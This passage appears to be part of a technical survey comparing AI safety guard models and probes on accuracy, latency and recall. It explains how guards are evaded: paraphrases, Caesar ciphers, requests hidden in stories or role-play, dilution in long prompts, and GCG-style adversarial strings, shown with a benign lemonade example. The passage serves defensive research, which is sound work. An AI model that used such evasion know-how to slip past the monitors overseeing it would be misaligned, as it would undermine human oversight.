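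This is only a tendency, because rewording a reply can change a guard model's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on paraphrases of replies. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, presumably because of the word "unsafe". When a guard rated a reply safe with high confidence, a paraphrase changed the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. When it rated a reply unsafe with high confidence, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases. Those high rates are uncertain, because round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that there were few unsafe replies, and because a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning.

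Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply nearly the same score. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 45% to 25%, and accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

### What one pass leaves out

A network with 32 layers updates each token's vector 32 times, whether the request is plain or hidden in a cipher. A longer text needs more total computation because it has more tokens, but the number of sequential updates stays the same. If a request is a riddle in a Caesar cipher, the monitor has to decode it, solve it and apply the policy within those 32 steps. A model that writes out its reasoning can use the result of one pass in the next.

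The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, is another limit. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, including the policy. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or near the end. An operator could cut such a prompt into sections for a small guard, but it could then miss a request split across sections.

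A probe can use everything that the protected model has processed, but averaging across tokens may hide a short harmful passage. Fifty harmful tokens among 900,000 contribute about 0.006% of the average. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe, which averaged, missed 99% of attacks in these long prompts. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead avoids this dilution but raises more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although its training data contained only short prompts.

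A monitor's accuracy also depends on the disguises in its training data. The selected probe's training data included neither public jailbreaks nor stories that conceal a request. The probe missed 2.4% of harmful requests in public jailbreaks but 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, probably because many public jailbreaks add text around a request and leave its wording intact, while a story replaces the wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a classifier, missed 21% of the stories, so they are also hard for a much larger model. Pinneri and Louizos found a similar dependence when they tested their retrained guards on unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. The larger Llama Guard 3 changed fewer of its confident "unsafe" verdicts than it had before retraining, but its rate of changed "safe" verdicts rose from 6.5% to 10%.

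A probability of 0.80 does not explain the verdict. Some guards also output a category of harm, which helps an operator sort cases but does not show which part of the request caused the flag. People can break a probe's score down exactly into each activation's contribution, but they can rarely tell what an individual activation represents. When a semantic monitor blocks a user by mistake, developers have no single rule to correct, so they usually add similar harmless examples to the training data and retrain the monitor.

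### Spending more computation on hard requests

Oldfield and colleagues designed Truncated Polynomial Classifiers (TPCs) to relax the first of these limits. A linear probe adds up the separate contributions of the activations. A TPC can also add terms for combinations of two, three, four or five activations:

s = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ·(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and sets how many activations each term combines. For each k, the classifier learns only 64 directions uₖᵣ and a weight λₖᵣ for each, which keeps it small. For Gemma 3 27B, the whole TPC has about 1.4 million weights, while giving every pair of activations its own weight would require nearly 29 million for the pairs alone.

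The researchers train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add the terms for one value of k at a time. The classifier therefore works at any stage, and an operator with little computing power can stop early for every request. The stopping point can also vary by request. With a margin of 0.2, for example, the TPC stops after the linear part if the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If the probability is 0.55, the TPC adds the terms for pairs and checks again, continuing until the result is clear or it has used all the terms.

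Oldfield and colleagues tested TPCs on WildGuardMix's 1,700 test prompts, using activations from four protected models. The table compares the full TPC's F1 scores with those of a linear probe and a small neural network about the same size as the TPC.

| Protected model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Full TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
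| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The improvements over the linear probe were small, from 0.04 to 1.35 points, but larger for some types of harm. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 points for requests about private information and requests involving social stereotypes. Stopping early often preserved the full classifier's F1 score while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per request than the linear probe. The researchers also trained TPCs on BeaverTails, another large dataset, but its labels apply to a question and its answer together, so they are only a rough guide to whether the question itself is harmful.

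In a separate comparison on WildGuardMix, a TPC on Gemma scored 88.5 and Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9, but the TPC had the advantage of training on examples from the same collection. A TPC has a fixed maximum number of terms, all of which use the same averaged vector z. Extra terms therefore cannot recover a short harmful passage that was lost in the averaging, or decode a cipher that the protected model did not decode in its own pass.

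### Where the signals appear in the model

A probe's results also depend on which layer it uses. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small probe on every layer of several open models. In Qwen3 4B, a probe on the initial token vectors could barely separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but a probe on the first layer separated them well. Across models, the two groups were strongly separable in the layers 50% to 70% of the way through the network.

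The early signal may reflect vocabulary more than harm. The training data consisted of 1,000 prompts with sexual content and 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home. Liu and colleagues matched the structure of the two sets, but the words still differed, and early layers mostly represent words.

Disguises such as role-play reduced the models' refusals by 41%, but the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. The models therefore still contained information associated with harmful requests when they complied. Liu and colleagues conclude that refusal training mostly affects a model's late layers, where a disguise can override that training. They caution that a probe can detect information the model does not use, so the result does not show that the model understood the user's intent.

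No single layer was reliable against every disguise. In Qwen3 4B, for example, an opening that presented the request as fiction was easy to detect in early layers but hard in the last ones. Liu and colleagues therefore built Sentinel, a classifier that combines activations from five to eight layers and adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt. It averaged 90% to 94% accuracy across four test sets, depending on the protected model, compared with 58% for Llama Guard 3. Three of those sets consist largely of sexual, violent or hateful prompts, which are close to Sentinel's training data. On the fourth, more varied set, its accuracy was about 84%, but it scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 60% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

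Combining layers also made Sentinel harder to evade. Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew all its weights and used a program similar to GCG to search for a string of tokens that would make Sentinel classify a harmful prompt as harmless. The search always succeeded against a version that used one layer, taking 13 steps on average. It succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full version, even with 500 steps, because changes that lowered the score in one layer often raised it in another.

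## What does a deliberative safeguard do that a single pass does not?

A deliberative safeguard can take as many steps as its operator will pay for, whereas a single pass has a fixed number. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If layer 20 of a 32-layer network detects that a message is in a cipher, only the 12 layers above it can use that result. If the model instead writes "each letter has moved one place", those words become part of the input to its next pass, where all 32 layers can use them. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this is the only way a standard language model can carry information from late layers back to early ones.

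### Why written steps add computing power

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves how much written intermediate steps help a simplified network with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without them, the network can only solve problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, so the limit on its sequential computation rises from the number of layers to T.

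They also trained small networks on several tasks. One was like following a ball under a row of cups while someone swaps them, where the effect of each swap depends on all the earlier ones. On such tasks, the networks needed only a few layers when they wrote out their steps, but needed very many layers or failed when they didn't.

Gaining this power takes more than a few written steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds one step. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the network can follow any procedure that reads a text symbol by symbol while tracking a fixed set of states. This result assumes standard conjectures in complexity theory.

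These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not say how much a particular guard can do in one pass. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the longest chain of elementary operations in one pass of a standard network:

D ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each token's vector, S is the number of tokens in the input, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a 3,000-token input, D is 32 × (48 + 12 + 17), or 2,464. Doubling the input adds only 32 operations to the chain. If the model writes 260 tokens before its verdict, the chain can pass through 261 passes and reach about 643,000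 operations.

Depth has not increased much in larger models. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Decoding "lemonade" letter by letter

Suppose a request contains "mfnpobef", which is "lemonade" in a Caesar cipher. A guard that writes out its work can move each letter back one place, from m to l, f to e, and so on. The decoded word is then in its input, and it can apply the policy to that word.

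A network could in principle decode all the letters at once, because none of them depends on the others. But if the cipher hides the bottled-sunshine riddle, the network must decode the words before it can solve the riddle, and solve the riddle before it can apply the policy. The theory therefore proves only that each added stage uses up some of a fixed number of layers, not that a single pass must fail on "mfnpobef".

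Early models had difficulty with even the first stage. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4 seven-letter words encoded with shift ciphers and told it the size of the shift. When it answered directly, it got no words right at most of the 25 possible shifts. When it wrote out the letters one by one, its average accuracy rose to 32%. Common ciphers were easier, probably because they were in the model's training data. In an example from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from a shift of 13, which is popular on internet forums. From a shift of 2, it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

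Written steps can also introduce errors. A model that decodes each letter correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight letters of "lemonade" right only 66% of the time. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy with written steps ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the hidden word was. A guard may therefore turn an unusual word into a more familiar one.

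Newer models can follow much longer chains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table that assigned numbers to words, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. Without written reasoning, even models with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters could not reliably handle more than six words. GPT-5 handled 2,176 with written reasoning. Addition can in theory be done in parallel, so the test measured what current models have learned to do in one pass, not the most one pass could do.

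### Guards that write out their reasoning

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write their reasoning before their verdicts. GuardReasoner judges whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Its training has two stages:

1. **Imitating written reasoning.** GPT-4o received 127,544 examples from public safety datasets, together with the correct labels, and wrote the steps leading to each label. This produced 460,659 steps, or 3.6 per example. The guard learned to reproduce the steps and the labels.
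2. **Practising on hard cases.** The guard answered each example several times, with some randomness. When some answers were right and others wrong, further training made it prefer a right answer and its reasoning to a wrong one. Examples with more wrong answers got more weight.

In the first stage, GPT-4o saw the labels in advance and wrote reasoning to justify them, so it could write a plausible argument for a wrong label. The second stage relies less on such justifications because the guard produces its own reasoning and the label only determines which attempts to reward.

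The largest GuardReasoner averaged an F1 score of 84.1 across the three tasks, compared with 63.3 for Llama Guard 3 and 78.6 for GPT-4o with written reasoning. The second training stage added only 0.7 points. The 21-point lead over Llama Guard 3 also reflects different training data, so it does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

People can also check written reasoning. Liu, Gao and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel the cases that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong. With the corrected labels, its average F1 rose to 91.0. This figure is too high because the annotators did not recheck the cases where the guard had agreed with the original label, and some of those labels may also have been wrong.

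Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, reversed the order. ThinkGuard gives its verdict first, then writes a critique that explains it. Larger models wrote critiques for examples from the BeaverTails dataset, and Wen, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 to produce both the labels and the critiques by minimising the sum of its errors on the two:

L = L(label) + L(critique)

With ThinkGuard, accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 65.2% to 81.2%, and macro F1, which weights each category of harm equally, rose from 49.4 to 76.4. Most of the improvement came from training on BeaverTails, since a version trained on the labels without the critiques reached 79.1% accuracy and a macro F1 of 75.4. ThinkGuard writes its critique after the verdict, so the critique can improve accuracy only through training. In use, ThinkGuard therefore works as a semantic monitor that can optionally explain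 its verdict afterwards.

### Guards that apply a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters that anyone can download. The operator writes a policy, and the model receives it along with the content to judge. The model writes out how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. Llama Guard also receives a policy, but has to apply all of it in one pass.

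Extra steps are most useful when a policy has exceptions. Suppose a company forbids lemonade recipes, except those published before 1900, but also forbids adapting the old recipes for modern kitchens. A user pastes in a recipe from 1861 and asks how many grams of sugar to use. A guard that writes its reasoning can go through the policy in order:

1. The text is a lemonade recipe, so the ban applies.
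2. The recipe dates from 1861, so the exception applies.
3. Converting the quantities to grams adapts the recipe for a modern kitchen, so the exception does not cover this request.

If the company thinks converting units should be allowed, the third step shows which sentence of the policy to rewrite. As with Llama Guard, the change needs no retraining.

The same guard can apply policies unrelated to dangerous content. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, describes a system that gives the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model a policy on confidential data to prevent leaks through AI coding assistants.

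Deliberative safeguards have a moderate advantage over older guards on standard tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 77.2 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on ten sets of prompts, compared with 73.6 for Llama Guard 3. Both guards did badly on one set, and across the other nine gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 85.2 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 77.7. Such tests measure agreement with each dataset's definition of harm, so they are weak evidence of how well a guard would apply a policy that an operator had just written.

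### Checks that compare several versions of a request

University of Pennsylvania researchers published SmoothLLM in 2023 as a response to GCG, an attack whose gibberish strings often stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM sends the protected model scrambled copies of a request and counts the refusals, without interpreting the request itself. If most of the replies are refusals, it returns a refusal. Otherwise, it returns one of the other replies.

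Let α be the chance that one altered copy of an attack still gets a harmful reply. If the copies are independent and their number N is odd, the attack wins the vote with probability

P = Σ C(N, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.2, the attack succeeds only 6% of the time. With α = 0.9, it succeeds 99% of the time, more often than a single altered copy would. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that random typos usually break. The story about the grandmother and the lemonade would survive a few typos in every copy.

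A safeguard that judges a restatement of the request, or of what the user wants, depends on the model that writes the restatement. If that model turns the bottled-sunshine riddle into "The user wants a lemonade recipe", even a word list can catch the request. If the model gets the riddle wrong, the safeguard will judge the wrong request.

### Protected models that reason about the policy themselves

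The protected model can also do this reasoning. In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which the company used to train its o1 reasoning models. It works as follows:

1. A model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, and writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
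3. The developers train the protected model on these examples with the policy removed from the input, so that it learns to recall the policy while reasoning.
4. In a further round of training, a judge that has the policy rewards good answers to new requests.

In one example from the paper, a user asks in cipher for advice on payments that police could not trace. o1 decodes the message and identifies the attempt to trick it in its chain of thought, then refuses.

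This approach needs no separate guard, and checking a request against the policy adds little time if the model already writes out its reasoning. But as with ordinary refusal training, there is no backup if a jailbreak misleads the model, and changing the policy means retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI put the policy back into the input, where operators can edit it.

OpenAI also changed the goal of the protected model's reasoning when it introduced "safe completions" for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that the policy allows, rather than choosing between a full answer and a refusal. For example, a user who asks for a forbidden recipe might get general information about the drink.

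### What the extra steps cost

A language model makes one pass for each token it writes. A guard that writes T tokens of reasoning and then a one-token verdict therefore needs T + 1 passes, compared with one for a semantic monitor. The passes must happen in order, because each depends on the token before it.

Computation grows more slowly than the number of passes. The first pass processes the whole request, while each later pass processes only one new token and reuses stored results. If a request has 500 tokens and the guard writes 260, the guard processes about 760 tokens, roughly 1.5 times as many as a single pass would. But it makes 261 passes in sequence, so the delay grows much more than the computation.

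Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, timed several guards with 8 billion parameters, processing eight requests at a time.

| Guard | What it does before the verdict | Time per request for the verdict | Extra time for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Nothing | 29 ms | Not available |
| ThinkGuard | Nothing | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
| GuardReasoner | Writes about 269 tokens of reasoning | 792 ms | None needed |
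| REALGUARD | Makes 1.6 unwritten reasoning steps on average | 57 ms | 245 ms |

Llama Guard 3 generated about 3 tokens and GuardReasoner about 285, so each additional token took about 2.7 milliseconds. At that rate, a guard that generated 100 tokens to decode the lemonade request would make 101 passes and take about 300 milliseconds. One that generated 1,000 tokens to decode and solve a long riddle would make 1,001 passes and take about 2.7 seconds. A user would hardly notice the first delay but would probably notice the second.

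*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes ARBITER, a guard that writes one argument that the content is safe and another that it is unsafe, then weighs them. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per request, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard without reasoning.

A server spends less time per request when it handles many requests together. Using software designed for this, Liu, Gao and colleagues measured an average of 36 milliseconds per request for GuardReasoner and 14 for a similar guard without reasoning. At those rates, one graphics processor could check a million requests in about 10 hours with reasoning or 4 hours without it. Each user would still have to wait for the guard to generate its reasoning token by token.

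REALGUARD reduces the delay by not writing out its reasoning. After each pass, the guard feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a token. It stops when its estimated probability that the reasoning is finished passes a threshold, or when it reaches a fixed limit. Its developers started with a trained GuardReasoner and gradually replaced the written reasoning with these vectors. REALGUARD's average F1 score was 84.9, compared with 84.0 for GuardReasoner, and it was almost 14 times faster.

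An average of 1.6 steps was enough to match 269 written tokens on these tests. Most of the test requests probably did not need a long computation, and much of GuardReasoner's accuracy may come from what it learned in training. For a long cipher, 1.6 steps might not be enough, since they add far less sequential computation than 269 tokens.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies the same idea to ARBITER. Handling one request at a time, the new guard was 19 times faster than ARBITER, or 133 times faster if it gave only a decision.

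Unwritten reasoning is harder to check. REALGUARD uses a second, smaller model to write an explanation when an auditor wants one. A language model rated up to 88% of these explanations acceptable. But an acceptable explanation may not describe the real cause of the verdict, because the second model also receives the request and could construct a plausible reason from that.

### Training with reasoning and answering without it

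Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the benefits of reasoning without using it in everyday operation. Their 4-billion-parameter guard from Ant Group, *DT-Guard*, outputs three short labels: the user's intent, the category of harm and the safety verdict. It still writes a few tokens before the verdict, but doesn't write out an argument for it.

Its training data contain 811,897 requests and replies, with labels and reasoning written by another language model. In the first stage, DT-Guard learned from a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. It then judged each training example three times, and the results determined what happened next:

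- If all three verdicts were right, the example needed no further training.
- If all three were wrong, DT-Guard trained on the correct reasoning and labels.
- If the verdicts were mixed, it learned to prefer its right answers to its wrong ones, much as GuardReasoner did in its second stage.

DT-Guard averaged an F1 score of 0.886 on ten sets of requests and 0.870 on seven sets of replies, or 0.878 overall. Qwen3Guard, which has twice as many parameters, scored 0.852 on requests, 0.863 on replies and 0.858 overall. Liu, Miao and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's best setting on each test, so the comparison was fair to it.

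More reasoning in the training data did not always help. The table shows the overall F1 score after different versions of the first stage, all with intent labels, and after the two later stages.

| Training | Overall F1 |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.856 |
| Reasoning in every example | 0.828 |
| Reasoning in a random half | 0.840 |
| Reasoning in all borderline examples and half of the others | 0.860 |
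| The previous version, plus training on consistent failures | 0.864 |
| The previous version, plus training on mixed verdicts | 0.878 |

Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and use. A guard trained to reach verdicts through long arguments does worse when it must give labels immediately. Including reasoning selectively recovered the loss, but improved on training without any reasoning by only 0.4 points. The largest single gain, 1.4 points, came from training on mixed verdicts.

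The paper reports neither DT-Guard's delay nor its accuracy with written reasoning switched on. It is therefore evidence that this kind of training can make a small guard more accurate, but not that the guard loses nothing by leaving the reasoning out. The theory gives a reason to expect some loss on the hardest disguises. Sheffield and colleagues note that training a model to do several reasoning steps in one pass does not make the pass deeper. DT-Guard can learn to look for a hidden purpose or recognise a common cipher, but any decoding still has to fit into the few passes that produce its labels.

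## Does reasoning make a guard more accurate on standard tests?

Guards that write out their reasoning score about the same as, or slightly higher than, guards that don't on standard tests, but they usually catch fewer harmful texts when the operator allows very few false alarms. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the reasoning and keep the model and training data the same.

### The case for reasoning

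In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA trained several guards from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples from WildGuardMix. One guard learned only the labels. The others also learned to write reasoning before the verdict, by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was given the correct labels. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on standard safety tests and on tests with custom policies that were not in the training data.

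| Guard | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run without reasoning | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning, all training examples | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Full reasoning, 500 examples | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained in both modes, run without reasoning | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained in both modes, run with reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

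Full reasoning added 0.9 points on the standard tests. That is not far above chance variation, since the scores of guards trained on different random samples of 5,000 examples had a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The gain on custom policies was larger, at 3.3 points, and came mostly from a test called CoSA. Its policies can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing graphic descriptions in a film project. Reasoning raised the CoSA score from 81.8 to 88.2, which fits the idea that writing out its reasoning helps a guard apply exceptions. But when Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, reasoning added 2.3 points on standard tests and only 0.3 on custom policies. The larger gain on custom policies may therefore depend on the model.

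Reasoning guards trained on 5,000 examples, about 6% of the full set, did as well as those trained on all of it. The guard in the table that used 500 examples was trained on them for 50 passes. With the usual number of passes, guards trained on 500 examples averaged only 74.6. Sreedhar and colleagues concluded that reasoning guards need less data than other guards, but they did not report results for a label-only guard trained on 5,000 examples, so the comparison is incomplete.

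On the standard tests, a guard that reasoned in one sentence, averaging about 15 tokens, did as well as one that gave a full explanation, averaging about 300. But on custom policies, the one-sentence guard scored 2.4 points lower. A guard took 19 milliseconds per text without reasoning, about 26 with one sentence of reasoning, and about 51 with full reasoning.

The last two rows of the table weaken the case for reasoning in everyday use. The guard in those rows learned from examples with and without reasoning, in equal numbers, and an instruction in the input turned its reasoning on or off. It did equally well on standard tests either way, so the benefit came from training, and writing out the reasoning afterwards added nothing. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach with CoLaGuard, which learns from written explanations and then, like REALGUARD,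 replaces them with unwritten steps.

Sreedhar and colleagues suggest leaving reasoning off while the policy stays the same and turning it on for a new policy. NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* (2026), a guard whose documentation cites their study, can run with or without reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that switches reasoning on and off automatically. It matched the F1 score of reasoning every time while reasoning only about a third of the time.

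### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Chegini and colleagues measured recall at fixed false-positive rates because F1 scores do not show how a guard performs at a strict threshold. They used two tasks: deciding whether a request or reply is safe, and hallucination detection, which means deciding whether an answer is faithful to a source text.

The safety task used nine models. One was a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training data. The other eight had no extra safety training. Five of these were ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three were reasoning models, including QwQ-32B. Each model judged the texts both with and without written reasoning. The score was the probability the model assigned to the verdict "unsafe", either immediately or after the reasoning.

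The fine-tuned classifier had the largest drop in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows its averages across nine test sets.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Recall at 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

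Reasoning raised average accuracy for seven of the nine models, but lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate for all nine. Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning lost only 2.3 points of recall, while QwQ-32B lost 23.6, falling from 31.7% to 8.1%. Reasoning did not raise average recall for any of the nine at false-positive rates of 3% or 5% either.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the default threshold. On ToxicChat, reasoning raised the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy from 86.7% to 92.6%. But without reasoning, the classifier could catch 85.9% of toxic prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, which would give an accuracy of about 94% because most ToxicChat prompts are harmless. Moving the threshold could therefore raise accuracy by more than reasoning did.

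Reasoning was more useful for detecting hallucinations, where the guard has to compare an answer with a document. With reasoning, Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, rose from 71.9% to 83.0% accuracy, although its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 46.5% to 35.4%. On one set of questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at the same false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's few mistakes on that set, where it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers even at the default threshold.

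*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 guards on 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical measure because a missed harmful text can do more damage than a false alarm. An operator who agrees could accept a 5% false-positive rate, but the models that Chegini and colleagues tested still had higher average recall on the safety task without reasoning.

### Why errors look certain after reasoning

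A guard that reasons reads its own argument before giving its verdict. If the argument ends with the conclusion that a request is harmful, "unsafe" becomes almost certain as the next word, even if the argument is wrong. Chegini and colleagues found that most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores after reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, many scores, including those for many of the errors, were between 0.3 and 0.7.

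The researchers stopped the guard's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. For one harmless ToxicChat request, this probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers had selected cases that ended in an "unsafe" verdict.

Extreme scores do not by themselves lower recall. If reasoning pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept the requests in the same order, recall at each false-positive rate would stay the same. Recall falls when some harmless requests come to score as high as harmful ones.

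The invented scores below show how accuracy can rise while recall at a strict threshold falls. The policy forbids lemonade recipes, and the test contains 5 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Request | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I make lemonade?" (harmful) | 0.72 | 0.980 | 0.850 |
| The same in German (harmful) | 0.66 | 0.970 | 0.815 |
| The grandmother story (harmful) | 0.61 | 0.990 | 0.800 |
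| The bottled-sunshine riddle (harmful) | 0.48 | 0.960 | 0.720 |
| The request split into pieces (harmful) | 0.41 | 0.030 | 0.220 |
| "When did Beyoncé release Lemonade?" (harmless) | 0.63 | 0.020 | 0.325 |
| "How do I make orange juice?" (harmless) | 0.58 | 0.010 | 0.295 |
| "Is lemonade bad for my teeth?" (harmless) | 0.55 | 0.997 | 0.774 |
| "What should I charge for lemonade?" (harmless) | 0.52 | 0.985 | 0.753 |
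| 96 other harmless requests | below 0.40 | below 0.02 | below 0.21 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard without reasoning catches three harmful requests and raises four false alarms. With reasoning, it solves the riddle and classifies the album and the orange juice as harmless, so it catches four harmful requests and raises two false alarms. Accuracy rises from 94.3% to 97.1%.

Suppose the operator allows a 1% false-positive rate, or one false alarm. Without reasoning, the guard still catches three of the five harmful requests at a threshold of 0.60. With reasoning, the threshold has to be above 0.985 to exclude the question about prices, so the guard catches only the grandmother story. Recall falls from 60% to 20%, even though the guard makes fewer mistakes overall.

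Averaging the guard's scores with and without reasoning keeps the strengths of both. At a threshold of 0.5, the average gives the same 97.1% accuracy as reasoning. At 0.76, it catches three harmful requests with one false alarm, as the guard without reasoning did. The two false alarms that looked certain after reasoning had only moderate scores without it, so the average ranks them lower.

Chegini and colleagues tested this kind of ensemble on real data, giving both scores equal weight. On the Covid-19 questions, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 79.2%, higher than in either mode alone. On the safety task, the ensemble gave Qwen2.5 32B an accuracy of 82.2%, slightly better than either mode. Its recall was 33.0%, compared with 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without. They reported no ensemble for the fine-tuned safety classifier, which had lost the most recall. An ensemble also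 saves no time, because the guard must still write out its reasoning.

Two simpler remedies worked less well. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-positive rate, but did not close the gap. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than using the probability of its verdict, and caught nothing at that false-positive rate on several test sets.

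### Training the same model with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in models that were already trained. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether reasoning is useful in training. Na trained the same models on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, either with the reasoning and labels or with the labels alone. Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder, on the labels alone. The F1 scores below are averages over three training runs.

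| Model | Parameters | Trained with reasoning | Trained on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard | 395 million | Not applicable | 82.90 |

The difference for Llama is too small to matter, since scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points between training runs. T5 did much worse with reasoning, but Na treats this as secondary evidence because T5 may be particularly weak at generating long texts. LeanGuard scored higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which scored 82.05 and 82.50. A small encoder can therefore be enough for these tests, but LeanGuard also starts from a newer base model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

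Na's result conflicts with GuardReasoner's own experiment, in which Liu, Gao and colleagues reported that training with reasoning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's F1 from 74.71 to 81.01. The two studies' scores with reasoning are close, but their scores without it differ by almost 7 points. GuardReasoner's label-only guard was probably poorly trained. Its label-only guards got worse as they got larger, falling to 67.48 at 8 billion parameters, which would be odd if the training had worked well.

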